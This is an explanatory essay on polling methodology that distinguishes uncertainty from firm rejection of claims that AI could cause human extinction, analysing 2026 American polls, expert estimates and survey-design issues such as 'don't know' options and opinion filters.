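# Public uncertainty and outright rejection of claims about AI risk

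## What separates doubt about a claim from rejection of it

Claims about AI risk are statements about harm that artificial intelligence may do, ranging from the modest (an AI error will cause a deadly accident) to the extreme (AI could end the human race). In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Field (2025) recounts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Pollsters now regularly ask the public about such claims. People who don't agree with a claim, unlike those who do, may have no view of it in common.

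Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* ("Americans believe AI could destroy humanity") reports on a September 2026 poll in which Politico asked 2,064 Americans about the risk that AI will one day destroy humanity. Seventeen percent were almost certain it would happen, 20% saw a serious risk and 26% a moderate one. Of the rest, 15% called the risk very small, 7% said there was none, and 15% could not answer. Combining these last three groups into a single 37% who did not rate the risk as moderate or higher would mix people who have made up their minds with people who have no view.

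A person is uncertain about a claim if they have no settled view on whether it is true, even if they have thought about it. They reject the claim if they judge it false or almost certainly false. The rejection is firm if they are highly certain and give the same answer when asked again later. A hedged answer is anything short of a clear yes or no, such as "not sure", "somewhat" or a mid-range percentage.

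### Five things inside one answer

Someone who says "I disagree that AI could cause human extinction" may be reporting how likely they think the harm is, how sure they are of that estimate, how worried they feel, how much the issue matters to them, or what they want the government to do. A person's view on one of these can fail to match their view on another, and there is evidence for several of these mismatches.

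How likely a person thinks a claim is differs from how certain they are of that estimate. Two people may both say 10%, one meaning "between 8 and 12" and the other "no idea, call it 10". A questionnaire has to ask about both likelihood and certainty to measure both. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI language models for a probability and for the interval they were 90% confident in. At maximum reasoning effort, the top of the interval was an average of 2.7 percentage points higher than at medium effort, while the best estimate barely moved. As Kauk says, model outputs are not beliefs, so the result is not evidence about the public, but it is a clear example of doubt about an estimate growing while the estimate itself barely changes.

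Worry is a feeling, and survey researchers have mostly left feelings alone. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, separate what people think about AI from what they feel and how they act. In the 189 opinion studies they drew on, 88% of the questions concerned thinking, 7% behaviour and 4% feelings. Even specialists do not worry strictly in proportion to the harm they expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth of 24 risks when the experts picked their top concerns, and twentieth by severity. (The comparison is rough. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, whereas everyone chose from the full list of concerns.)

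The salience of an issue, meaning how much it matters to someone, affects whether they act on their opinion about it, though not reliably. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) cites an older American survey on gun control. Among opponents, 9% of those who thought the issue "not too important" had written a letter or given money, compared with 56% of those who called it "most important". Among supporters, the share was between 5% and 7% at every level of importance.

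People's policy preferences don't follow from how likely they think destruction is, either. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted AI development paused, but only 37% saw a serious risk or near-certainty of destruction. So at least 11% of the sample wanted a pause without rating the danger above moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports another September poll, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A legislator can infer little about which of these policies a person would support from the fact that they reject the extinction claim.

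### Five people who decline to agree

Suppose a pollster asks five people whether they agree that AI could cause human extinction, and none of them says yes.

| Person | How likely is it? | How sure of that estimate? | What lies behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | Has never thought about it | Has no estimate | No opinion |
| Nurse | Changes with the argument in mind | Not sure | Ambivalence |
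| Actuary | 2%, after study | Quite sure | A low estimate |
| Engineer | Anything from 0 to 50% | Very unsure | Wide uncertainty |
| Teacher | Impossible | Certain | Rejection |

The bus driver has no opinion to report. If the pollster presses him and he says "disagree" to be polite, his answer is a non-attitude, made up on the spot. The nurse, by contrast, has strong considerations on both sides and can't settle between them. She may still seem convinced on a given day. Graham describes how people with mixed considerations may feel briefly confident when the ones that come to mind all happen to point the same way.

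The engineer has thought about the question and concluded that the evidence doesn't narrow the answer much. She may well have read more than the other four, but she is easy to mistake for the bus driver because both might tick "don't know".

Only the teacher firmly rejects the claim, and only if he would give the same answer next spring. Although he is certain about extinction, he might still worry about AI and jobs, and want strict rules for that reason. The actuary, who puts the chance of extinction at 2%, might worry about it more than the nurse does.

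### The informed 2%

The actuary is hard to classify because she thinks the odds are 98 to 2 against the claim, which sounds a lot like "almost certainly false", the definition of rejection given above.

Whether she rejects the claim depends largely on its verb. She rejects, or very nearly rejects, the claim that AI *will* cause human extinction, but her 2% estimate, read literally, supports the claim that AI *could* cause it. She declined to agree with the second claim because "could" in ordinary speech suggests a chance worth raising. Another actuary with the same estimate might have agreed.

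Another difference is that the teacher is sure the claim is false, while she is sure the chance is about 2%. Both may say "very" when asked "How certain are you of your answer?", which is a problem for any survey that treats high certainty plus disagreement as proof of rejection.

The difference between them appears when they get new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, a person multiplies their prior odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If that ratio is ten, the actuary's odds go from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%. The teacher stays at zero if he really started there. If by "impossible" he meant one in a million, he moves to about one in a hundred thousand, too small a change to notice. People don't revise their beliefs this neatly, but the calculation shows why the difference between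 2% and 0% is larger than it looks.

A 2% estimate is not unusual among people who study the subject. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports how likely a panel of AI experts thought it was that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Extinction is a more extreme outcome, so its probability should be lower. In the slow scenario, an actuary who gives extinction a 2% chance is therefore at least as alarmed as the median expert, and a rule that classified her view as rejection would also classify the views of at least half the panel that way.

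Any report of doubt or rejection should name the claim, because a person can dismiss extinction from AI and still fully expect an AI-driven disaster. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and members of the public gave 35%.

Graham refuses to name a level of certainty at which one kind of belief turns into another, because any such line is arbitrary. That seems right for doubt and rejection too, whether the cut-off is 1% or 0.1%. The actuary doesn't firmly reject the "could" claim, but she comes close to rejecting the "will" claim. Readers can learn more about her view from her estimate, the range around it and the wording of the question than from either label.

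### Non-attitudes and misinformation

Researchers have studied both the bus driver's kind of response and the teacher's. Research on the bus driver's kind began with a 1964 essay by the American political scientist Philip Converse, which examined a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin toss.

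Gradual changes of opinion don't seem to explain the mismatched answers, because answers given four years apart matched as well as answers given two years apart. Converse proposed that on such questions the public splits into a hard core with fixed views and a remainder who answer at random. This would explain a 65% match rate: if 30% of people have fixed views and 70% answer at random between two options, half of that 70% will match by luck, which adds 35% to the 30%. The name "non-attitudes" came later, in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

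Graham notes that the model's strict split between random answers and fixed views fitted only one of eight questions, which concerned the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. For the other seven, the results were compatible with answers somewhere between the two. Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that a person holds a real opinion, since someone choosing at random between two sides will give the same answer in three interviews one time in four.

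Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, looked back on this work and urged researchers to pay at least as much attention to the opposite of a non-attitude, an attitude held with conviction. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000) had already done so for beliefs about facts in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*. They objected that scholars treated everyone who got a political fact wrong as ignorant, and they distinguished the uninformed, who have no belief about the matter, from the misinformed, who firmly believe something false.

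One way to tell doubt about a claim from rejection of it is to ask people how confident they are in their answers. In a telephone survey of Illinois residents, about 300 people answered six multiple-choice questions about welfare and rated their confidence after each one. Most people got each fact wrong, and on every question a majority felt very or fairly confident. On most of the questions, the people whose answers were furthest from the truth were the most confident. For example, 47% of those who correctly said that 7% of American families were on welfare were confident, compared with 74% of those who said 25%. The exception was the question about welfare's share of the national budget, where people who answered correctly were slightly more confident.

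Random guesses tend to cancel out across a large sample, but confident errors that lean the same way shift the overall result. Kuklinski and colleagues also expected the misinformed to be the ones who resist correction.

Later researchers have added categories between the uninformed and the misinformed. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, Li and Wagner (2020) identify an "ambiguous" group. Graham distinguishes blind guesses from "miseducated" ones, in which a person reasons from half-relevant memories to a wrong answer. His repeat interviews suggest that many people who claim complete certainty about a falsehood are making miseducated guesses.

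### Why the comparison carries over only in part

Unlike the questions in the welfare quiz, the question of how likely AI is to end the human race has no known answer, and experts disagree widely about it. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Estimates also vary widely among AI researchers more generally. Kauk reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

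Some experts dispute the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions, arguing that their framing promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many others who think the risk is negligible also declined, the survey's figures understate how common that view is among researchers.

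Half of the method applies to the extinction claim. A pollster can ask people who reject the claim how sure they are, then ask again in six months to learn how firm the rejection is. But a survey can't show whether they are mistaken.

An objection to this is that when informed people's estimates range from 0% to 70%, complete certainty is an error whatever the truth turns out to be. That may be right, but it applies equally to someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone. It also depends on a judgement about how much confidence the evidence permits, which has to come from outside the survey.

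Rejection of the claim can still rest on misinformation in the strict sense. A person who rejects it because "no AI researcher takes this seriously" is wrong about a checkable fact, since half of the researchers in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5% or more. Pollsters could count the people who hold that belief and describe them as misinformed about the debate, but that would not justify calling them misinformed about the risk.

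Many readers will think of climate change as a comparison. As with the welfare quiz, people's beliefs can be checked against established facts. Hochschild and Einstein (2014), in *It Isn't What We Don't Know that Gives Us Trouble*, therefore treat Americans who are wrong about global warming as misinformed.

### "Denial" and "scepticism"

The word "denial" has the same problem. In current usage, saying that someone denies a claim implies that the claim is true and the person won't accept it. That is fair for global warming, but the risk of extinction from AI is still in dispute, and calling someone's rejection of it "denial" assumes that the risk is real.

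Some authors still use the word "denial". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, separate "AI Risk Denialism", which dismisses the idea that the dangers exist, from "AI Risk Skepticism", which accepts that AI could do harm but doubts how much. This is a useful distinction, close to the one between rejection and doubt. But they also describe denialists as people who think the benefits of AI far outweigh its risks, a view that someone who puts the risk at 2% could easily hold. And they classify all sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the arguments are mistaken. An earlier paper with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also uses "denial" for one kind of objection but allows that some of the deniers' reasons are more substantial than wishful thinking.

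Field drops the term "denial" and defines AI risk scepticism as "doubt towards AGI threat models or the belief that AGI risks are unfounded". Field takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A threat model is an account of how such a system would cause harm. The definition is neutral about who is right, but it groups doubt with rejection, the two positions that most need separating. An engineer who can't narrow her estimate of the risk below 50% and a teacher who is certain the risk is zero could both count as sceptics.

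## What national polls say about how many are unsure and how many reject the risk

Several American polls in 2026 asked about claims that AI could end humanity and sorted the responses into four or five categories. Their headline figures differ widely. In the spring, YouGov (2026) found 45% of Americans concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at 73% in September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. These polls appear in the table with the Politico poll described earlier, which the London firm Public First carried out. Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own.

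| Poll | What people judged | Sample | Concerned, or sees a risk | Unconcerned, or sees little risk | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | How concerned they were, "if at all", that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in online panel | 45% (18% very, 27% somewhat) | 38% (22% not very, 16% not at all) | 18% |
| Politico and Public First, 13–15 September | The risk that AI will one day destroy humanity | 2,064 adults, online | 63% (17% almost certain, 20% serious, 26% moderate) | 22% (15% very small, 7% none) | 15% |
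| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Adults, random telephone numbers | 73% (38% very, 35% somewhat) | 25% (14% not so, 11% not at all) | About 2% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, 9–13 October | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 2,545 adults, randomly recruited online panel | 33% (high risk) | Within the other 67% | Within the other 67% |

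The closest thing to rejection in the table is the 7% who told Public First that there was no risk. The actuary, with her 2%, would probably have joined the 15% who called it very small. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) combines these two groups into a single 22%, so a reader can't tell that about two-thirds of them see some risk.

Public First also asked the question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. The Ukrainian-language news site Irtafax (2026), in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("They want to slow down AI development"), reports that the share who thought the risk very small or non-existent ranged from 22% to 33% across the six countries, so Americans are at the low end. Among Americans, 17% thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12% across the six.

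The October figure is the least informative about doubt or rejection, because the 67% who didn't call the risk high could include people who think it moderate, people who think it zero and people who skipped the question.

Quinnipiac and Ipsos used probability samples, drawn at random from the population, while YouGov used an opt-in panel, which people choose to join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves opt-in polls out of its comparison of American surveys because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% agreed when the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Such errors matter most for small shares, because the same few careless respondents distort a share of 7% proportionally far more than a share of 45%. YouGov weights its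 sample to resemble the adult population, but its margin of error of 3.8 points covers only chance variation, not errors caused by who chose to join.

Sample quality can't explain most of the spread, though. Quinnipiac's 73% and the October poll's 33% both come from probability samples taken within weeks of each other. The questions differ, and so does the threshold for counting someone as alarmed. The autumn results are much closer if only the strongest answers count: 38% were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, 37% expected destruction or saw a serious risk in Politico's, and 33% saw a high risk in the October poll. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, since "very concerned" and "high risk" don't mean the same thing.

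### When 45% becomes a majority

In YouGov's poll, 45% of Americans were concerned that AI will end the human race, 38% were not concerned, and 18% were not sure. Those concerned were a minority of everyone interviewed, but they were 54% of those who gave an opinion.

Both figures are correct. The 45% is the share of the whole country that reports concern, while the 54% is the share among people who took a side. The 54% is an estimate for the whole country only if the unsure, when pressed, would split the way everyone else did, and nobody knows whether they would. Total concern would stay at 45% if none of the unsure turned out to be concerned and reach about 63% if all of them did, and about three in ten would be enough for a majority.

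Even the 54% is a narrow majority. It is based only on people who gave an opinion, so its margin of error is wider than the full sample's, at a little over four points, which puts the low end of the range at almost exactly 50%.

Dropping the unsure respondents also raises the unconcerned share. The 16% who were "not at all concerned" become 19% of those with an opinion. Campaigners on either side can therefore get a bigger number this way.

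In Quinnipiac's poll, excluding the roughly 2% who gave no answer only raises the 73% to 74%. The number of people counted as unsure depends heavily on the answer options a pollster offers, which the next section covers.

### Who is unsure and who is unconcerned

In the same survey, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about fifteen other possible results of AI, from deepfakes to lost jobs, with each person seeing ten of them. Between 8% and 19% were not sure, depending on the harm. For extinction, 18% were not sure, the same share as for crime and just below the share for the reinforcement of social biases. But 16% were not concerned at all about extinction, compared with between 2% and 6% for the other harms.

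The table below gives YouGov's results on extinction for some of the main groups. The last column leaves out the unsure.

| Group | Concerned | Not at all concerned | Not sure | Concerned, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 45% | 16% | 18% | 54% |
| No college degree | 46% | 13% | 22% | 59% |
| College degree | 43% | 21% | 10% | 47% |
| Under 30 | 43% | 8% | 22% | 55% |
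| 65 and over | 44% | 17% | 15% | 52% |
| Democrats | 52% | 12% | 12% | 59% |
| Independents | 38% | 17% | 22% | 49% |
| Republicans | 48% | 17% | 17% | 58% |

Education makes the clearest difference. People without a degree were more than twice as likely as graduates to be unsure, and graduates were more likely to be not at all concerned. In the full sample, 46% of people without a degree and 43% of graduates were concerned about extinction. Excluding unsure respondents widens the gap from three points to twelve, so the apparent link between education and less concern depends heavily on whether they are counted.

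People without degrees were more likely than graduates to answer "not sure" about extinction, but this probably has little to do with extinction itself. The same pattern appears for other harms. 24% of people without a degree and 8% of graduates were unsure how concerned they were about AI helping criminals, and 18% and 7% were unsure about harm to mental health. Some people may choose "not sure" more readily whatever the subject, or know less about AI in general.

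The graduates' lack of concern is more specific to extinction. 21% of them were not at all concerned about it, compared with 13% of people without a degree. The gap was smaller for the other harms compared here. On mental health the figures were 7% and 5%, and on job losses they were 3% and 4%. Graduates seem to treat the extinction claim differently from the rest, perhaps because more of them have heard it and concluded that it is wrong. The poll doesn't show whether they had good reasons.

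Only 8% of people under 30 were "not at all concerned," half the national share, but people under 30 were no more concerned than people over 65. They more often chose "not very concerned" (27%) or "not sure" (22%), so a low share of "not at all concerned" answers doesn't necessarily mean alarm.

Uncertainty was also more common among Hispanic Americans (26%) and Black Americans (22%) than among white Americans (16%). YouGov interviewed only 156 Hispanic and 141 Black respondents, so the figures for those groups could be off by several points. People with family incomes under $50,000 were more likely to be unsure (20%) than those with $100,000 or more (11%). Men and women differed only slightly. 16% of men and 20% of women were unsure, and 15% of men and 17% of women were not at all concerned.

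Concern was lowest among independents, at 38%, partly because so many were unsure. Among people with an opinion, independents were still about ten points below both parties.

### Concern and belief

YouGov and Quinnipiac asked about concern, while Public First asked about risk. Writers often report answers about one as if they were about the other. Roser reports Quinnipiac's 73% figure and then says that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Landymore does the reverse, putting a headline about terror on a poll in which people rated a risk.

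Roser's conversion is the safer of the two, because it would be odd to be concerned about something one thought impossible. But it only works in one direction, since people who aren't concerned may still believe there is a risk. It also doesn't show how large a risk the concerned have in mind. YouGov asked about the "possibility" that AI will end the human race, and one person may answer according to how likely extinction seems, another according to how terrible it would be. The actuary could say "not very concerned" on the first reading and "very concerned" on the second without changing her 2% estimate.

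A variation on the question suggests that many people don't work out a probability before they answer. A few weeks before its AI survey, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. Because AI is a technology, concern should have been at least as high as it was for AI. It was 41%, slightly lower than for AI, though chance could account for a difference that small. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference in the share who were unconcerned, which was 45% for a technology and 38% for AI. Naming AI probably brings to mind a specific danger that the general phrase doesn't.

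Questions about likelihood also have problems. In 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Nuclear weapons led with 70%, and the threats ranked somewhat differently by likelihood than by concern. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes, and only 16% picked robots or AI, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

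The 16% doesn't mean that belief had collapsed since 2023, because respondents could pick at most three threats, and someone who thinks AI quite likely to end humanity could still leave it out if other threats seemed likelier. More Democrats than Republicans picked climate change (56% and 12%), which may partly explain why fewer Democrats picked AI (12% and 18%). The following spring, Democrats were slightly more concerned than Republicans about AI ending the human race.

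YouGov asked people in Britain about belief more directly on 10 September 2026, in a daily question on whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Answering "unrealistic" comes closer to rejecting the risk than answering "not very concerned" does, but it would still group people who think extinction is impossible with people who give it a one-in-a-hundred chance.

### What the answers can hide

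People who say they are "not at all concerned" about extinction may think it won't happen. They may also expect it but see no point in worrying about something they can't prevent, or they may not much care what happens to humanity after they die. Only the first group rejects the risk, and a single interview can't show whether their view is firm.

The polls give a rough idea of how many people are unconcerned about AI without rejecting the risk. In YouGov's poll 16% were not at all concerned, as were 11% in Quinnipiac's, but only 7% told Public First that there was no risk. If those figures described the same people at the same time, more than half of YouGov's unconcerned group would see some risk or have no view on it. The polls surveyed different people months apart, so this comparison only illustrates the gap. There is also some evidence that people can believe in the risk without treating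 it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that most voters who think extinction from AI is likely don't name AI among their top two issues.

"Somewhat concerned" is just as hard to interpret. It was the most popular answer in YouGov's poll, and it suits someone with a considered, moderate worry. The bus driver, who has never thought about the matter, might also pick it because it sounds sensible. If he does, he is counted in the 45% despite having no real opinion.

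The 18% also doesn't include everyone who is uncertain about the claim, because it counts only people who said they were unsure how concerned they were. The engineer, whose estimate runs from 0 to 50%, might be very concerned because she can't rule extinction out, and the poll would then not record her doubt. When YouGov asked the same sample to forecast whether AI systems will ever become conscious, 27% were not sure. That is a different subject, so we can't infer from it how many would be unsure about the likelihood of extinction, but it is a reason to think the share could be higher than 18%.

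When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own, 2% volunteered a much broader rejection of the risk, saying there would be no harm to humanity. The poll didn't offer that answer, so the share who believe it is probably higher.

### What changed during 2026

In the table, concern is 28 points higher in September (73%) than in April (45%), but much of that gap may have nothing to do with people changing their minds.

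Part of the 28-point gap between the YouGov and Quinnipiac polls comes from people who were unsure. Without them, 54% of YouGov's respondents and 74% of Quinnipiac's were concerned, a gap of 20 points. Even if every unsure person in YouGov's poll had been concerned, the total would have been about 63%, still ten points below Quinnipiac's. The wording must account for some of the rest. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is easier to be concerned about than YouGov's AI that "will cause the end of the human race", since people can survive a threat. Quinnipiac's respondents were also interviewed by telephone, while YouGov's answered online, and the two firms recruited them differently. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can say how many of the 28 points reflect a change of opinion.

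The news could also have added to the total. Landymore reports that shortly before the Politico poll, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Public First began interviewing on 13 September, within days of both events. Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Polls taken that month may reflect a lasting shift or a brief scare, and the October poll can't show which because Ipsos asked a different question.

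Comparisons are more reliable when one pollster repeats a question. When Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on daily life, 55% of Americans expected more harm than good in March and 53% did in September, while 34% expected more good both times. So a rise in general pessimism about AI does not explain any real increase in Quinnipiac's survival figure. But people can keep the same view of AI in their daily lives while changing their minds about its danger to humanity.

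Elsewhere, polls show a party divide, though its size depends on the level of risk being measured. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a poll of 18–21 September. A CBS News poll that ended on 18 September found that views on AI did not closely follow party. The Politico results show how both findings could be true. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of Donald Trump's voters and 17% of Kamala Harris's thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, but 26% of Harris voters saw a serious risk, compared with 17% of Trump voters. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

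The best evidence of a real change comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives. It is less clear when liberals became more worried. Much of the rise might have come over the summer, since 52% of Democrats were concerned in the spring of 2026, but many Democrats don't call themselves liberal, and those who do may already have been more worried than the rest of their party in April. A later section considers whether political leaders contributed to the change.

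## How answer options create or hide uncertainty

YouGov counted 18% of Americans as unsure and Quinnipiac only about 2%, probably in part because the two pollsters handled that answer differently. YouGov showed "not sure" on the screen as a choice. Quinnipiac's interviewers, like most who work by telephone, recorded such an answer only if the person volunteered it. Survey researchers measure the effect of such differences by splitting a sample at random and giving each half its own version of the same question. Because chance alone decides who gets which version, a large gap between the halves must come from the difference between the versions.

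### A "don't know" option

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip a question, and half the sample also saw a "don't know" option beneath the two answers.

People who weren't shown a "don't know" option skipped 10 times out of 19,240 chances. People who were shown it chose it or skipped 2,868 times (15%). So a survey that lets people skip but doesn't offer "don't know" will record almost nobody as having no opinion. One participant, who was asked the estate tax question both with and without the option, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

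On the estate tax, 38.5% of respondents chose "don't know", and 20% did on capital gains tax, but only about 6% to 13% did on the other six issues, which included abortion and the minimum wage. A majority wanted to repeal the estate tax when the question didn't offer "don't know", but "don't know" became the most common answer when the option was added.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two American survey researchers, found in 1979 that many people say they don't know only when a survey offers that option. They called these people "floaters". It is harder to establish how floaters answer when the option is missing. If they choose at random, they should pull the result towards an even split, and Elkjær and Wlezien found some sign of this among people who knew little about politics. That group divided almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to choose, but when "don't know" was available,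 only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Well-informed people's answers hardly changed. On three of the eight issues, though, the poorly informed didn't move in the expected direction, and across the whole sample the balance of opinion shifted by only about one point, which could be chance.

Forced guesses matter most when measuring small groups, such as people who reject the extinction claim. In the Politico poll, 7% saw no risk that AI would destroy humanity and 15% couldn't answer. Suppose the pollster had asked only whether there was any risk, with no "don't know" option, and half of that 15% had said no. The share seeing no risk would have roughly doubled to 14.5%, even though no more people actually rejected the claim. The share seeing some risk would have risen from 78% to 85.5%, a much smaller proportional change.

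### The dispute over offering it

Many pollsters deliberately leave out "don't know". They follow Jon Krosnick and colleagues, who in 2002 analysed face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and concluded that the option encourages "satisficing", or settling for an easy answer to save effort. On this view, people who could work out an opinion in half a minute choose "don't know" instead, so the survey loses part of its sample without getting better answers from the rest.

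Others think most people who say they don't know are telling the truth. Robert Luskin and John Bullock tested this in 2011 with factual questions about politics, where a researcher can check whether someone who says "don't know" actually knows the answer. Their randomised experiment with live interviewers found no evidence of hidden knowledge. *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (Brown and Pope, 2021) reports the same result on two online platforms. But on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks, workers did hide knowledge behind "don't know". Brown and Pope think the site's quality checks had trained them to avoid errors.

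The political scientist Jeffery Mondak argued that cautious people say "don't know" where bolder people with the same knowledge guess, so offering that option makes cautious people look less knowledgeable than they are. However, *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* found little partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers.

None of this refutes Krosnick and colleagues, because they were writing about opinions, and a person can know little about AI and still have a view on whether it will kill everyone. Elkjær and Wlezien tried to study opinions by asking people how sure they were of each answer. People who were offered a "don't know" option but didn't choose it were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it, by a fifth of a standard deviation on average and by three times that on the estate tax. So the option seems to remove answers that people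 are unsure of. But that doesn't quite settle why people choose it, since those most tempted to save effort may also have the weakest opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien conclude that both explanations are partly right, with saving effort more important on familiar issues and lack of opinion more important on obscure ones.

People may also answer "don't know" to hide their opinion. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that some did this to avoid giving a socially unacceptable answer about racial integration. Someone who expects AI to end humanity, or who thinks the idea is ridiculous, might do the same if they feared disapproval.

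Whether to offer a "not sure" option depends on what a pollster wants to know. Leaving it out does little harm when measuring the balance between two sides on a familiar issue, but it can do a lot when measuring the share of the whole public that rejects a claim. The extinction claim doesn't look like a familiar issue, since YouGov's 18% unsure is close to the figure for capital gains tax. The stronger case is for offering the option, then asking those who choose it which way they lean and reporting the leaners separately. This deals with most of the worry about effort without making anyone invent a view.

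### Asking first whether people have an opinion

An opinion filter asks whether people have a view on an issue before asking what that view is. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of them. Without a filter, about a third of people favoured or opposed the bills. With one, the share fell to about one in ten, according to *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010).

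George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a made-up law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975. HuffPost reports that in several surveys on invented or unknown laws, between 20% and 40% of Americans gave an opinion. In one experiment, the share giving an opinion fell from 24% to 4% when people could say they hadn't thought much about the issue.

These answers are non-attitudes, but people seem to base them on a guess about what the bill is about rather than choose at random. In 2006, Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain about two bills with Schuman and Presser's old titles, as if Parliament were considering them, and 15% took a side on the "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on the "Agricultural Trade Bill". Supporters of the first outnumbered opponents two to one, whereas random answers would have split about evenly. Labour voters were more likely than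 others to support the second, perhaps because they took it to be about aid and debt in poor countries, which were in the news.

People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on a bill that didn't exist, while those who did well on a short political quiz were less likely to. The link with interest was stronger when interviewers asked about interest before asking about the bill, perhaps because people who had just said they were interested felt obliged to have a view.

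Mentioning a politician's position in a question can make made-up answers look like firm partisan disagreement. HuffPost and YouGov asked about the fictitious Public Affairs Act again during Barack Obama's presidency, in an online poll that offered "unsure" as an option, and 85% chose it. But when the pollsters told respondents that Obama wanted the act repealed, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they told respondents that Republicans in Congress wanted repeal, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

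Even people's answers to factual questions can partly express party loyalty. Bullock (2013) reports experiments in which small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on political facts. Pollsters can't use that method on the claim about extinction from AI, because nobody can check which answers are correct.

Many people have heard the claim that AI will end the human race, so respondents probably make up answers about it less often than they do about an imaginary law. But someone who has never considered extinction may still answer based on whether they like chatbots or trust the people who sell them. If they say "no", their answer counts as a rejection of the claim, even though they were answering a different question.

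A filter would remove many such answers, but it might remove some genuine ones too. *'No Opinion'-Filters* (1989) reports experiments in which stronger filter wording led people to expect harder questions, which may be why fewer of them give an opinion. Asking "Have you thought enough about extinction from AI to have an opinion?" might therefore put off people who have a simple view but fear a technical quiz. The teacher from the earlier example, who is certain that AI can't cause extinction, might also truthfully answer "no" because he finds the idea too silly to spend time on. The survey would then record him as having no opinion.

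### A middle option

Roser compares five American surveys that used probability samples and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 37% chose the middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. About six in ten therefore took a side, compared with nearly nine in ten on Quinnipiac's March question about AI's effect on daily life.

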